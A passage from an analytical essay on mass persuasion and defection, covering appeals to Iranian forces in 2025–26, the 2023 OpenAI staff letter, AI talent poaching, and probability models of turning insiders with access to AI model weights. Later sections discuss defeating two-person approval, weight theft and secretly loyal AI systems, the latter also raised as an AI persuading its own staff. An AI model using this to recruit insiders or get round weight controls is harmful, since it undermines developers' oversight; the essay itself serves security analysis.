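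This answer works only if the state or group wants to keep the promise and can make its own troops obey. A distant government may have nobody nearby to receive a surrendering unit, which may be one reason amnesty offers to Iranian forces in 2025 and 2026 did not lead to mass defection. A government can also disown an AI's promise more easily than an elder can disown his own, because it can blame a software error. A written record of the promise would make that harder, but the commander's own side could use the record to convict him if they found it on his phone.

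Negotiating with many garrisons at once also makes mistakes more likely. If an AI makes 300 separate agreements, the attacking army has to keep all of them, and every artillery crew and checkpoint has to know which units to let through. The AI might promise a garrison safe passage along a road that one of the army's units has orders to shell, and one such mistake could end the talks with all the other garrisons.

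## Iran in 2025 and 2026: direct appeals without mass defection

Israel and the United States appealed to Iran's forces from a distance while bombing them in two wars, whereas the Taliban could walk up to an outpost and accept its surrender. Israel began the first war on 13 June 2025, and the two countries began the second together on 28 February 2026. The strikes killed many of Iran's senior commanders and, in 2026, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but no large part of the armed forces is known to have changed sides.

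People, not AI systems, made all the known phone calls to Iranian officers. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) describes other uses of AI. An Israeli journalist thought Israel had very likely used AI to process data for choosing targets, and researchers found fake accounts spreading AI-generated images of a bombed prison. The researchers suspected Israel was behind the accounts, which an Israeli official denied.

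### Twelve hours to make a video

Hours after the first strikes of June 2025, Persian-speaking operatives working for Israel began phoning senior Iranian officials, according to *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general*, a Washington Post report by Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati. One source estimated that they contacted more than 20 officials. The newspaper obtained a recording of a call to a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), a force that protects the regime and is separate from the regular army. The caller gave him 12 hours to escape with his wife and child, and told him to make a video disowning the government. The general asked how to send it. Other officials got letters under their doors or messages through their spouses, and some talked with the Israelis several times.

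It is unclear whether the general made the video. One source believed he was still alive and in Iran. Western security officials told the Post that they had seen no sign of defections among high-ranking officers. *Survival over Defection*, by the political scientist Saeid Golkar for the Middle East Forum, also found that no commander had defected.

According to the Post's sources, the callers wanted to confuse the leadership and frighten second- and third-tier officers out of replacing the dead, so defection may not have been the main aim. An Israeli official, who had an interest in making Iran's leaders look weak, said the more serious candidates were refusing the jobs. Such refusals would weaken the command without anyone defecting.

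The demand for a video probably weakened the threat's effect. In the earlier example, with *b* = 10, *c* = 6 and *k* = 2, a soldier stays if he thinks his side has at least a 40% chance of holding. If a death threat raises *c*, the harm he expects from fighting on, to 8, that threshold rises to 60%. But a video would mark the general as a traitor while he and his family were still in Iran. If that raises *k*, the harm he expects from leaving, to 6, the threshold falls to 20%.

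Israel made many more calls in the second war. JNS's *Mossad is calling senior Iranian commanders and pressuring them to stand aside* reports that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, made hundreds in about three weeks. In one recording, the agent names a police commander's daughter, wife and parents and warns him that he will share Khamenei's fate unless he sides with the people. The commander swears that he is not an enemy, says he is already a dead man and begs for help. The agent had plenty of personal data but used it to show the commander that Israel was watching him, not to tailor an argument to his concerns.

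In these calls, the agents asked for less than a video. They told commanders to stand aside if there was an uprising, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in To Vima's *Israel Is Hunting Down Iranian Regime Members in Their Hideouts*. An officer could do that by keeping his men in barracks and inventing an excuse. But the uprising never came, and Malekafzali (2026) notes in an opinion piece, *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making*, that no major protests followed in any Iranian city. Nobody can therefore tell whether the commanders would have stood aside.

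The police commander may have meant what he said, or he may have said whatever he thought would keep him alive. He ran the police force's intelligence and protection branch, so he may also have been playing along. Israeli intelligence sources gave the recording to JNS, which published his name, whereas the Post had withheld the general's name and removed his voice. After the second recording came out, any officer considering a sympathetic reply had reason to fear that his own side would hear it.

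### Pahlavi's list of would-be defectors

In late June 2025, Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, announced a way for soldiers, police and officials who wanted to join him to get in touch with him. Viewers of the satellite channel Iran International scanned a QR code on their screens and filled in a form, according to its report *Exiled prince opens secure channel for Iranian security forces to defect* (2025). Pahlavi warned them not to scan codes from social media.

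The numbers that he and his supporters gave rose quickly.

| Date | Number given | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2025 | Hundreds | People who had joined since the advertisement began |
| The following weeks | About 20,000 | People who had submitted the form |
| 26 July 2025 | More than 50,000 | Government and military insiders |
| January 2026 | More than 100,000 | People from the security apparatus and ministries |
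| 9 February 2026 | More than 160,000 | Applicants, many from security, military and state institutions |

The 20,000 figure comes from Golkar's monarchist sources, and the next comes from Iran International's *Exiled prince says 50,000 insiders back Iran regime change* (2025). Holly Dagres reports the January figure in the Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors*. The last figure appears in the Washington Examiner's *Iran crown prince’s phantom army of the Revolutionary Guard defectors exposed* (2026), an opinion piece by two of Pahlavi's critics.

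A completed form does not show who filled it in. It might come from a civilian, someone who has already registered, or an intelligence officer. Golkar mentions allegations that the regime was feeding the campaign false information. Pahlavi said in July 2025 that his team was checking identities, but Dagres knew of no government that had offered to help vet the registrants. Even a real colonel who registers has not yet disobeyed an order and can change his mind.

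If half of the 100,000 were genuine and one in five of those served in an armed unit, that would leave 10,000 people. *Constrained Shield* (Little, 2026), a paper from an analysis group at US Central Command, puts the regular army alone at about 420,000. The 10,000 would be less than 2.5% of a force that size, and they would be scattered and unable to identify one another.

The registrants' best opportunity to act came in January 2026, when security forces put down nationwide protests by shooting demonstrators. An Iranian official said at least 5,000 people had died, while Pahlavi says 40,000. The Insider's *Not on the brink*, written before the second war, judged that the security services were still cohesive. Some registrants may have quietly refused to fire, but too few to stop the killing.

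The authorities seemed worried. According to a report reposted by the blog haifadiarist (2026), the Guards' intelligence arm issued a statement threatening to put soldiers on trial for "defiance, desertion, or disobedience". The line later disappeared from the statement. An analyst quoted in the report thought officials feared causing panic.

In a July 2026 Reuters interview, Pahlavi denied contact with the Guards' senior command but said that individual members had sent him messages. His critics in the Washington Examiner say he made up his contacts, and cite as proof that his X account accepts messages from only 66 accounts. That proof is weak, because the messages could have come through another service or before he changed the setting.

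But Pahlavi has not provided much evidence either. In September he said that officials were quietly withholding cooperation. The Levant Files' *Pahlavi's "Quiet Defections" Claim Looks More Like Psychological Warfare Than News* (2026) objects that he named no units or checkable cases, and that he could explain any lack of visible defections by saying they were still secret. The next month he launched a sign-up bot on Telegram. Aslani's *Reza Pahlavi's Latest Telegram Bot* (2026), published on a site hostile to Pahlavi, asks what the earlier recruits had achieved and who was protecting them. The second question matters even to his supporters, because would-be defectors could be killed if Iranian intelligence obtained a list of them.

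### An offer of immunity with no way to accept it

At 9:52 a.m. on 28 February, soon after the second war began with explosions in Tehran, the popular prayer-time app BadeSaba broadcast the message "Help has arrived" to its users. Over the next half hour, it sent messages telling soldiers to lay down their weapons and promising amnesty, according to Olejnik. The messages also threatened the regime's "repressive forces" with punishment, according to Hackread's *Popular Iranian App BadeSaba was Hacked*.

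*Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that people had downloaded the app more than 5 million times from Google's store. Nobody claimed the hack at first, but a senior Israeli defence official later told NPR that Israel was responsible. A soldier who saw the alerts could at least guess that many comrades had seen them too, which he would not have learned from a phone call.

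On the same day, President Donald Trump promised "total immunity" to members of the Guards, the armed forces and the police who laid down their weapons, and certain death to those who did not. The Washington Institute points out that neither he nor Israel publicly explained how to accept the offer, and neither publicly offered money or a safe country to go to. The campaign was mainly an air war, so most soldiers had no enemy troops nearby to surrender to. The CIA invited Iranians to make contact through social media, but Iran's government had shut down the internet.

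Other statements made the promise harder to believe. On 17 March the Israeli army's Persian-language account vowed to hunt down members of the Basij, the Guards' militia, at checkpoints, in tents and "in every place where they are present", according to FDD's *Israel Targets Tehran Regime’s Repression Infrastructure* (2026). A Basij member who read this could not tell whether he would be safe if he went home.

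American policy also changed in June, when the United States signed a memorandum with Iran agreeing not to interfere in the country's internal affairs, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). An officer who had accepted the offer in March and stayed in Iran would then have been at the mercy of the government he had abandoned.

### Reports of widespread desertion

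On 31 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the strikes were causing "widespread desertions" and shortages of key personnel. Trump spoke of many military defections. Militarnyi's *Desertions, Supply Shortages, and Fractures Between the Army and IRGC* repeats Iran International's report of rising desertions, which relied on the channel's own sources.

Opposition groups told similar stories. In Weiss's *'Nothing to Save'*, Maneli Mirkhan, whose organization plans for a democratic transition, repeats a Tehran taxi driver's account of a Basij commander. The commander threw his phone into the rubble of a bombed building and said many comrades were doing the same so that the regime would think they were dead. Mirkhan said that families were urging their sons to stay home, and that most of those asking her group for a way out were ordinary members and mid-level commanders. If the story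 is true, getting rid of his phone also made the commander harder for any persuader to reach.

Analysts who looked for high-level defections found very few. Dagres counted five, two in January and three during the war. Four of the defectors were diplomats and one was an interior ministry official. In *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, Asadzade (2026) found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership. In *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, Izadi (2026) judged in April that the Guards could still fight and were gaining political power.

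The two accounts can both be partly true because they concern different people. Dagres thinks the American officials were mostly describing low-level personnel who shirked or deserted. Some officers reportedly left their barracks, and others left missile and Basij units. Late pay and neglect by commanders contributed, and some men went home to be with their families. Reports of children at checkpoints suggest adults were missing. A diplomat's defection in Europe is easy to confirm, but the shutdown made it very hard to check how many men had left a base in Iran, and nobody has published a reliable count.

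A little more evidence appeared after the April ceasefire. Alhurra interviewed a man who described himself as a major in the Guards for *Defectors Describe Cracks Inside Iran’s Revolutionary Guard*. He had left his base near Tehran by saying his son was ill, then fled to Azerbaijan with his family. He said senior commanders hid in safe places and left lower ranks in bases the commanders knew would be bombed. He did not mention an enemy message. A colonel who had fled to Turkey agreed to an interview but withdrew at the last moment because he feared Iranian agents would find him.

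The major also said that Guards intelligence had arrested 20 of his colleagues for working with the Mossad, when they had only asked for better food and more consideration for their situation. The arrests made him more afraid and may have led him to escape sooner. Israel's calls could have encouraged the kind of suspicion that drove out committed soldiers in the Spanish Civil War. But this is one anonymous man's account, and the regime had many other reasons to look for spies.

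Alhurra also writes that thousands of Guards members had been leaving their positions daily since the war began. At 2,000 a day, that would be 80,000 over forty days of war. Little notes that the Guards are smaller than the regular army of 420,000, so they would have lost more than 19 percent of their members. It is hard to see how they could have remained an effective force after such losses.

Later reports describe strain but no collapse. Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) reports that in August the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, reshuffled the top security team to prepare for a long confrontation with the United States. Malekafzali recounts that the Mossad's new director dismissed the heads of its intelligence directorate and its Iran division the same month. In September, The Yeshiva World's *IRAN IN CRISIS* relayed an Israeli television report that some Guards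 members were leaving because their salaries no longer covered basic expenses. The television report relied on one unnamed source, though the motive is plausible and unrelated to persuasion.

### Why so few changed sides

Researchers disagree about how much ideological belief prevents defections. Dagres attributes the lack of defections among the political elite largely to ideological commitment and deep loyalty. Golkar argues that commanders stay to survive. Clerics watch for dissent in every branch, each branch has a separate counterintelligence service, and many commanders' families profit from state contracts that they would lose by leaving. He also reports that about 40% of military training covers ideology, but this doesn't show how many officers believe it.

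An offer of safe asylum could have helped decide between the two explanations. If Golkar is right, some commanders would probably have accepted it, whereas true believers would have refused. Nobody publicly made such an offer, so both explanations fit what happened.

They agree that leaving is dangerous. Golkar describes an attempt to abduct a former naval officer in Turkey and a plot to kill a military defector in the United States. The Associated Press (2026) reported that during the war the government detained relatives of exiled opponents and threatened to seize their property. A commander who escaped might still leave behind parents whom the government could detain.

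Khamenei's death tested another explanation. In 2025 Golkar wrote that senior officers owed their careers to Khamenei and would lose their futures if he fell. But the officers did not break away when an air strike killed him. This fits better with Asadzade's argument that power in Iran is spread across the Guards, the Basij, the courts and religious bodies, so the system can survive the loss of one man. Dagres adds that after the first war the security services had four layers of active and retired officers ready to fill empty posts. Still, Khamenei's son Mojtaba had close ties to the Guards, so many officers may have expected him to protect the positions his father had given them.

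The bombing may have made some people more loyal. Asadzade reports that civilian deaths, and Trump's suggestion that Iran's map might change, stirred fears that foreigners would break up the country. One woman whom security forces had beaten at earlier protests joined a pro-government rally for this reason. Izadi surveyed 2,667 Iranian adults in 2024, before and after Iran's first direct attack on Israel. Support for a political role for the Guards was about 35 percentage points higher afterwards. But different kinds of people may have answered before and after the attack, and some may have become more afraid to criticize the Guards. The survey also covered the general public, so it is weak evidence of how soldiers felt two years later under much heavier bombing.

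Soldiers also had good reason to expect the government to survive, so *p* in the earlier model stayed high. Dagres notes that numerous intelligence assessments predicted the government would survive. Its supporters held rallies every day from the start of the war, often displaying guns, so anyone thinking of defecting could see that many others remained loyal.

For most soldiers, staying was also less dangerous than the callers implied. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's leadership emerges from war battered and transformed* (2026) cites an Israeli estimate that 6,000 military and security personnel died. That would be one in 70 if all of them had belonged to the 420,000-strong regular army, and the death rate across all of Iran's forces would be lower. Senior commanders and Basij members at checkpoints faced a much higher risk.

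Fear of captors' revenge and expectations of survival probably explain the lack of mass defection better than ideology does, because they affect both believers and cynics. The regular army is a partial exception. Little reports that analysts consider its conscripts more likely to defect than the Guards, but that the regime has usually avoided ordering them to fire on protesters. Many conscripts may therefore never have received an order they would have refused.

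### What more callers could have added

The shutdown blocked online contact but not every phone call. The Mossad still reached commanders by phone after the internet had gone down. An AI system with a synthetic voice could have used the same phone lines to call tens of thousands of people instead of hundreds. It could also have listened to their problems, which the known callers hardly did. The general's call lasted less than four minutes and consisted mostly of threats.

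Patient recruitment of individuals has apparently worked better than direct appeals. In an interview with The Times of Israel, a former Mossad agent described a trained unit of agents inside Iran who were armed and able to guide missiles. The former agent said that people from enemy countries work for Israel for several reasons, including personal gain. Such recruits have handlers and specific tasks, and they can act without waiting for thousands of others.

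A soldier who wanted to leave would have asked an AI caller where to go, who would protect his family and what would happen if the government survived. The United States and Israel had not publicly answered any of these questions. In Colombia, a guerrilla could walk into a government building and claim a known set of benefits. Nobody made Iranian soldiers a comparable offer, so the lack of mass defection does not show how they would have responded to one.

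## The staff who control critical AI systems

Unlike an Iranian officer, an engineer at an American AI company can resign at any time and may have a better-paid job within a week. Civilian technical staff can also coordinate with colleagues much more easily than officers can.

Far fewer people control critical AI systems than serve as soldiers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about 770 employees in November 2023. Only some employees of an AI company can access the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers and try to remove its safeguards. AI researchers often know one another from earlier jobs and keep in touch when they move. The technicians and guards at data centres, which house the computers, can also quit, though nobody offers them the sums that top researchers get. In a military AI unit, desertion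 laws apply to uniformed members, but civilian contractors can usually quit.

An attacker could harm such an organization in two ways. In a walkout, so many people leave that the rest cannot run or supervise the system. In insider compromise, a handful of people stay and misuse their access, for example by handing over the weights or weakening a safeguard.

Even in a small team, many people would have to walk out to leave a system understaffed. Suppose a system needs six people on duty day and night. That takes 1,008 hours of work a week, or just over 25 people working 40 hours each. A team of 30 could lose four people and keep working 40-hour weeks, or lose thirteen if the rest worked 60-hour weeks for a while. But losing the people who monitor an AI system could be worse than losing its operators, because a soldier who walks away stops fighting, while an AI system may keep running without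 its monitors.

### The OpenAI staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and the vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of a later trial (2026). Over the weekend the staff turned against the board. About 500 had signed a letter of protest when it appeared on Monday, and more than 700 by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 staff, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day.

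The employees wrote that they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board stepped down. According to ABC13, they said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The board was at first prepared to test whether they would really quit. But Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told the staff, "we didn't lose a single employee".

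Nobody left, but almost the entire organization had openly withdrawn its obedience from the people legally in charge, which counts as defection in the sense used here. The deal came four days after the firing.

The letter solved a coordination problem that private conversations do not. Employees could learn that hundreds of colleagues had signed and that this was public knowledge. Nobody had to resign first, because the threat took effect only if the board refused. Signing was also legal, whereas a soldier who signed such a letter would give prosecutors evidence of mutiny. Senior people signed too, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman.

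Microsoft supplied the credible guarantee. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing papers for a new subsidiary by the day after the firing. The subsidiary would also have taken over employees' shares in OpenAI. *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (Gulf News, 2026) gives one co-founder's estimate of the cost as about $25 billion, and *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, testified that Microsoft's involvement made the threat to leave much more credible and changed the board's calculations. Staff also had other offers. The head of the software company Salesforce promised to match researchers' pay and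 extended the offer to employees on American visas, according to Fortune (2023).

Lehmann and Zhukov's rule for soldiers helps explain why the guarantee mattered. An employee stays as long as *p* > (*c* − *k*) / *b*, where *p* is now the chance that the company holds together. Suppose *b* = 10 and staying has a small personal cost, *c* = 1. If leaving costs nothing (*k* = 0), she stays unless she puts that chance below 10%. If another company offers her a job and takes over her shares, leaving may bring a gain of 6, so *k* = −6 and the cut-off rises to 70%. Modest doubts are now enough to make her leave, and hearing that 500 colleagues have signed could easily raise such doubts.

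It is less clear how many would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had done so, and refusing may have felt riskier if Altman was coming back. Employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation, and Fortune (2023) judged that the sale would almost certainly not happen without Altman. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Many others probably wanted to save the company too. A foreign government that wants an AI company to stop working could not easily use a letter like this one, because the OpenAI staff were threatening to leave in order to get their old company back.

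### Meta's recruitment drive

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to persuade leading researchers at rival companies, one at a time, to join it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met candidates in person and made offers that could exceed $100 million for the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He reportedly sent some of the pitches through WhatsApp (Calcalist).

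Meta's recruiting drive won over individuals and small groups. Four OpenAI researchers joined on a single day in June, according to Fortune (2025). A few days later, Zuckerberg named 11 recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a memo (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's research chief told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home. The 11 recruits were a tiny share of the three companies' workforces, and Fortune (2025) relayed a claim that several researchers had turned Zuckerberg down and chosen OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta was seeking only a few exceptional people, so the small number doesn't show how many would have left for a good offer.

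Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had about 50 employees. Meta approached more than a dozen of them, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta's $1 Billion Job Offer*. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) repeated a report that the offers ranged from $200 million to over $1 billion, spread over several years, and that nobody accepted. Meta disputed details and said it had made offers to only a handful of people.

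The refusals did not last. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, turned down a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, joined Meta months later and has since left, according to Calcalist. In January 2026 several of the start-up's staff moved to OpenAI together, and a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money was the main reason for the departures. By August four co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health. A persuader who is refused may therefore succeed months later, once the person's circumstances or workplace have changed.

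Meta could also make enforceable promises. A researcher can read a contract, show it to a lawyer and sue if the company breaks it. Those who regret the move can often go back, and The Decoder reported that some of Meta's new recruits left for OpenAI within weeks. An anonymous chatbot can't offer a contract or a job to return to. It could make the first contact for an employer or government that can offer them. But Meta's experience suggests that even enormous offers from a well-known person do not alone cause a mass departure. The OpenAI staff acted together because they were all reacting to the same event.

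### Protests and dismissals in 2026

Staff at competing companies have since organized across company lines. In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* explains.

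A second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Willison gives the number as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, which means many signatories were agreeing with their bosses. The statement is therefore weak evidence that signatories would defy an employer, though it is good evidence that they have a strong professional network.

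In February, several researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned over their concerns within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Since AI conversations mobilize mainly people who already agree, an appeal to conscience would probably work best on the staff most worried about AI, many of whom supervise the systems. A campaign that persuaded them to quit could leave a company with its engineers but too few people to check their work.

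In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers the internal memo and public statement in which OpenAI gave its account. The public record does not show who is right.

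Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They had worked with outside safety organizations, and two of them had helped investigate a security incident. A company has to stop staff from passing secrets to an enemy, but the same staff may need to share sensitive findings with independent experts. If employees cannot tell which contacts the company allows, honest ones may speak up less or leave.

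### One insider among 500

A campaign too weak to cause a walkout could still turn an insider. Suppose 500 people have access to a critical AI system, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of turning each of them. The expected number who change sides is 0.5, which would make no difference to an army. But the chance that at least one changes sides is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, and the chance that at least two do is about 9%.

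The 0.1% is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate. Recruiters working for China did find a few Taiwanese officers willing to sell a promise to surrender, so the chance is not zero even when the penalty is prison. A company can also have more insiders than employees. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft gained the right to place 20 of its own staff inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees.

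Many organizations require a second authorized person to approve their most sensitive actions, such as copying the weights. Suppose the 500 people work in 100 teams of five, and only a teammate can approve a request. Each team contains ten possible pairs, so there are 1,000 pairs. The chance that both members of a given pair have changed sides is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million. The chance that at least one team contains such a pair is therefore about 0.1%, compared with a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 has changed sides. If any of the 500 could approve anyone else's request, any two insiders could work together, and the chance that there are at least two would be 9%.

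The second person also has to check the request properly. If honest approvers accept one bad request in ten, and each insider tries once, the chance that someone succeeds rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Careless approval is then a much bigger danger than a second traitor. A plausible excuse might be enough to get a bad request approved, without the persuader having to turn the approver.

These calculations assume that each person decides independently, which is rarely true of persuasion. Teammates have the same manager and often the same complaints, so a message that convinces one may convince the next. The first insider persuaded also knows which colleague is angry. If one AI system conducts all the conversations, it can reuse whatever worked.

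Suppose instead that each team has a 1% chance of being in serious trouble, perhaps because the company has cancelled its project. Each person in a troubled team has a 10% chance of changing sides, and nobody in the other teams does. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the risks are different.

| Outcome among 500 people | Independent decisions | Shared trouble within teams |
|---|---|---|
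| At least one insider | 39% | 34% |
| At least two, in any teams | 9% | 12% |
| At least two in the same team of five | 0.1% | 8% |

The chance of finding a single insider falls slightly, but the chance of defeating two-person approval rises about eightyfold. An approver from another team, with a different manager, would give better protection in this example, because two teams are much less likely to be troubled at the same time than one team is to contain two angry people.

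Mass persuasion is risky here too, because any employee can report it. If each of the 500 has just a 2% chance of telling the security staff about a suspicious approach, the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. An attacker who contacts only 20 people would go unreported about two times in three, but if each person had a 0.1% chance of being turned, the attacker would have only a 2% chance of turning anyone. To have a good chance, the attacker has to know whom to approach or disguise the approach so that nobody thinks it worth reporting. AI researchers already get unexpected messages from recruiters, so a hostile message may not stand out.

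The persuader might also be an AI system that the staff operate. Employees talk to such systems all day and have reason to trust them, so it would not face the suspicion that a stranger would. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warned of this possibility but did not test it.

### Fewer people with more control

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal model weights, including bribing or coercing employees. It recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats. In the example above, reducing the number of people from 500 to 50 would cut the chance of at least one insider from 39% to about 5%.

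AI developers have disclosed some measures of this kind. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that employees need approval from several people to access storage that holds model weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including two-person authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because weights are large files, these limits should make them harder to copy unnoticed.

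Those disclosures describe the rules but not how often they fail. Anthropic's policy at the time also did not require this level of security to withstand "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included people with access to the systems that process model weights. Attackers would most want to recruit these people. Two-person authorization should still hinder them, but the company did not promise that it would stop them.

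Limiting access creates a different danger if the few who keep it want power for themselves, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group may no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues especially worry that a few leaders could have sole use of the most capable systems, or could secretly train systems to be loyal to them. A government or military could then adopt a secretly loyal system without knowing whom it served.

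On this argument, staff would lose influence as a group, but each remaining person would become more important. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 partly because the company could not run without the employees who had threatened to quit. If AI had done most of the work and 20 people had been enough to keep the company going, the board could have ignored everyone else as long as those 20 stayed. An attacker would also have had only 20 people to study.

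The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps could fail. The systems might not be reliable enough to replace so many people, and rival companies, courts and the rest of the armed forces could resist. Having fewer insiders would also give outsiders fewer people to win over, so the total risk might fall even if each success did more damage. The total risk depends on whether outsiders or the organization's own leaders are the greater threat, and nobody has good evidence on that.

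Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties and that several separate institutions have access to the most powerful capabilities. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with RAND's advice, since every additional institution brings more people an attacker could approach. Letting many people inspect the records of what a system does, but only a few change the system, would partly address this. Two-person approval can also restrain a chief executive, but only if the second person can refuse without losing their job.

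## Defences and what they cost

Armies can resist a persuasion campaign in ways an AI company cannot. They can confiscate phones, imprison deserters and post armed men behind the front line. They can also give soldiers better reasons to stay. Each defence interrupts a different step between the first message and a collapse, and several can weaken the loyalty an army depends on.

### Phones, families and shutdowns

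In March 2026 some Russian soldiers in Ukraine were ordered to delete Telegram, one of the ways to contact Ukraine's surrender hotline. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian soldiers ordered to delete Telegram as nationwide block begins* (2026) relays reports from pro-war channels that military police were checking phones. Anyone who refused risked being transferred to Storm-Z, penal units with extremely high death rates. According to one channel, the orders probably came from individual units rather than the defence ministry, because commanders elsewhere were still using Telegram to run their units.

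Russia's security service gave spying as the reason for its warnings about Telegram, saying without evidence that the app was working with Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine banned Telegram from official devices in 2024 after its head of military intelligence said that Russia could read users' private messages, according to Bukvy's *Ukrainian officials and military personnel to be banned using Telegram*. The ban does not cover soldiers' own phones, so they can still message their families, but it does little to stop a persuader.

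Russia's restrictions were harder on its soldiers. The head of one pro-Kremlin party said Telegram was soldiers' only way to keep in touch with loved ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The authorities agreed only to delay slowing the app in the war zone, to give the army time to switch to Max, a state-backed replacement. But Meduza's *The Kremlin spent years building a messenger to replace Telegram* (2026) cites a report that soldiers at the front had been advised to stop using Max because it was not secure enough.

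The army also relied on Telegram for its own work. The Insider's *Meat grinders with VPNs* describes troops using it to communicate at the front and volunteers using it to raise money for equipment. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman found it hard to imagine that front-line communications depended on a messaging app. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian military police are checking soldiers’ phones for Telegram*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, expected the deletions to worsen a command crisis that began when Russian forces lost Starlink satellite internet in February.

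Some soldiers apparently planned to cheat. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Soldiers Resist Orders to Install State Messaging App MAX* repeats a claim by Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian underground movement, that soldiers would buy a second phone to show inspectors and that officers would ignore the deception. Atesh has an interest in making Russian discipline look poor, but the strike on Makiivka had already shown that soldiers disobey phone bans. No published count seems to show whether fewer Russians contacted the hotline after the deletions.

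A phone ban could make some messages more effective. The Colombian appeals worked by reminding guerrillas of their families, and a soldier who has not heard from home for two months may already be missing his. If he hears a forged plea from his mother, he cannot call her to check. An army could reduce this harm by arranging regular calls on phones that connect only to numbers registered by soldiers' families. Strangers could not easily get through, but soldiers would have to assume that their officers were listening.

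Shutting down a whole region's internet affects many more people. The Kyiv Independent's *As Telegram falters, communication with occupied Ukraine is breaking down* describes civilians in occupied areas losing their main link to relatives across the front. A shutdown may also leave phone lines open to an attacker, as Iran's did.

Data protection does not harm soldiers in this way. If fewer brokers sold lists of personnel, an attacker would have more trouble finding soldiers to contact, although nobody can take back the lists already sold. Suppose better protection halved the number of working phone numbers in the earlier example, so that a round of messages started about 13 conversations instead of 27. The attacker could partly make up for this by sending more messages to the numbers that still worked.

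### Warnings and practice against manipulation

A soldier who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this on 3,208 Americans who talked with an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct AI systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the answers may favour one side.

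The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not changed views much in the first place. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

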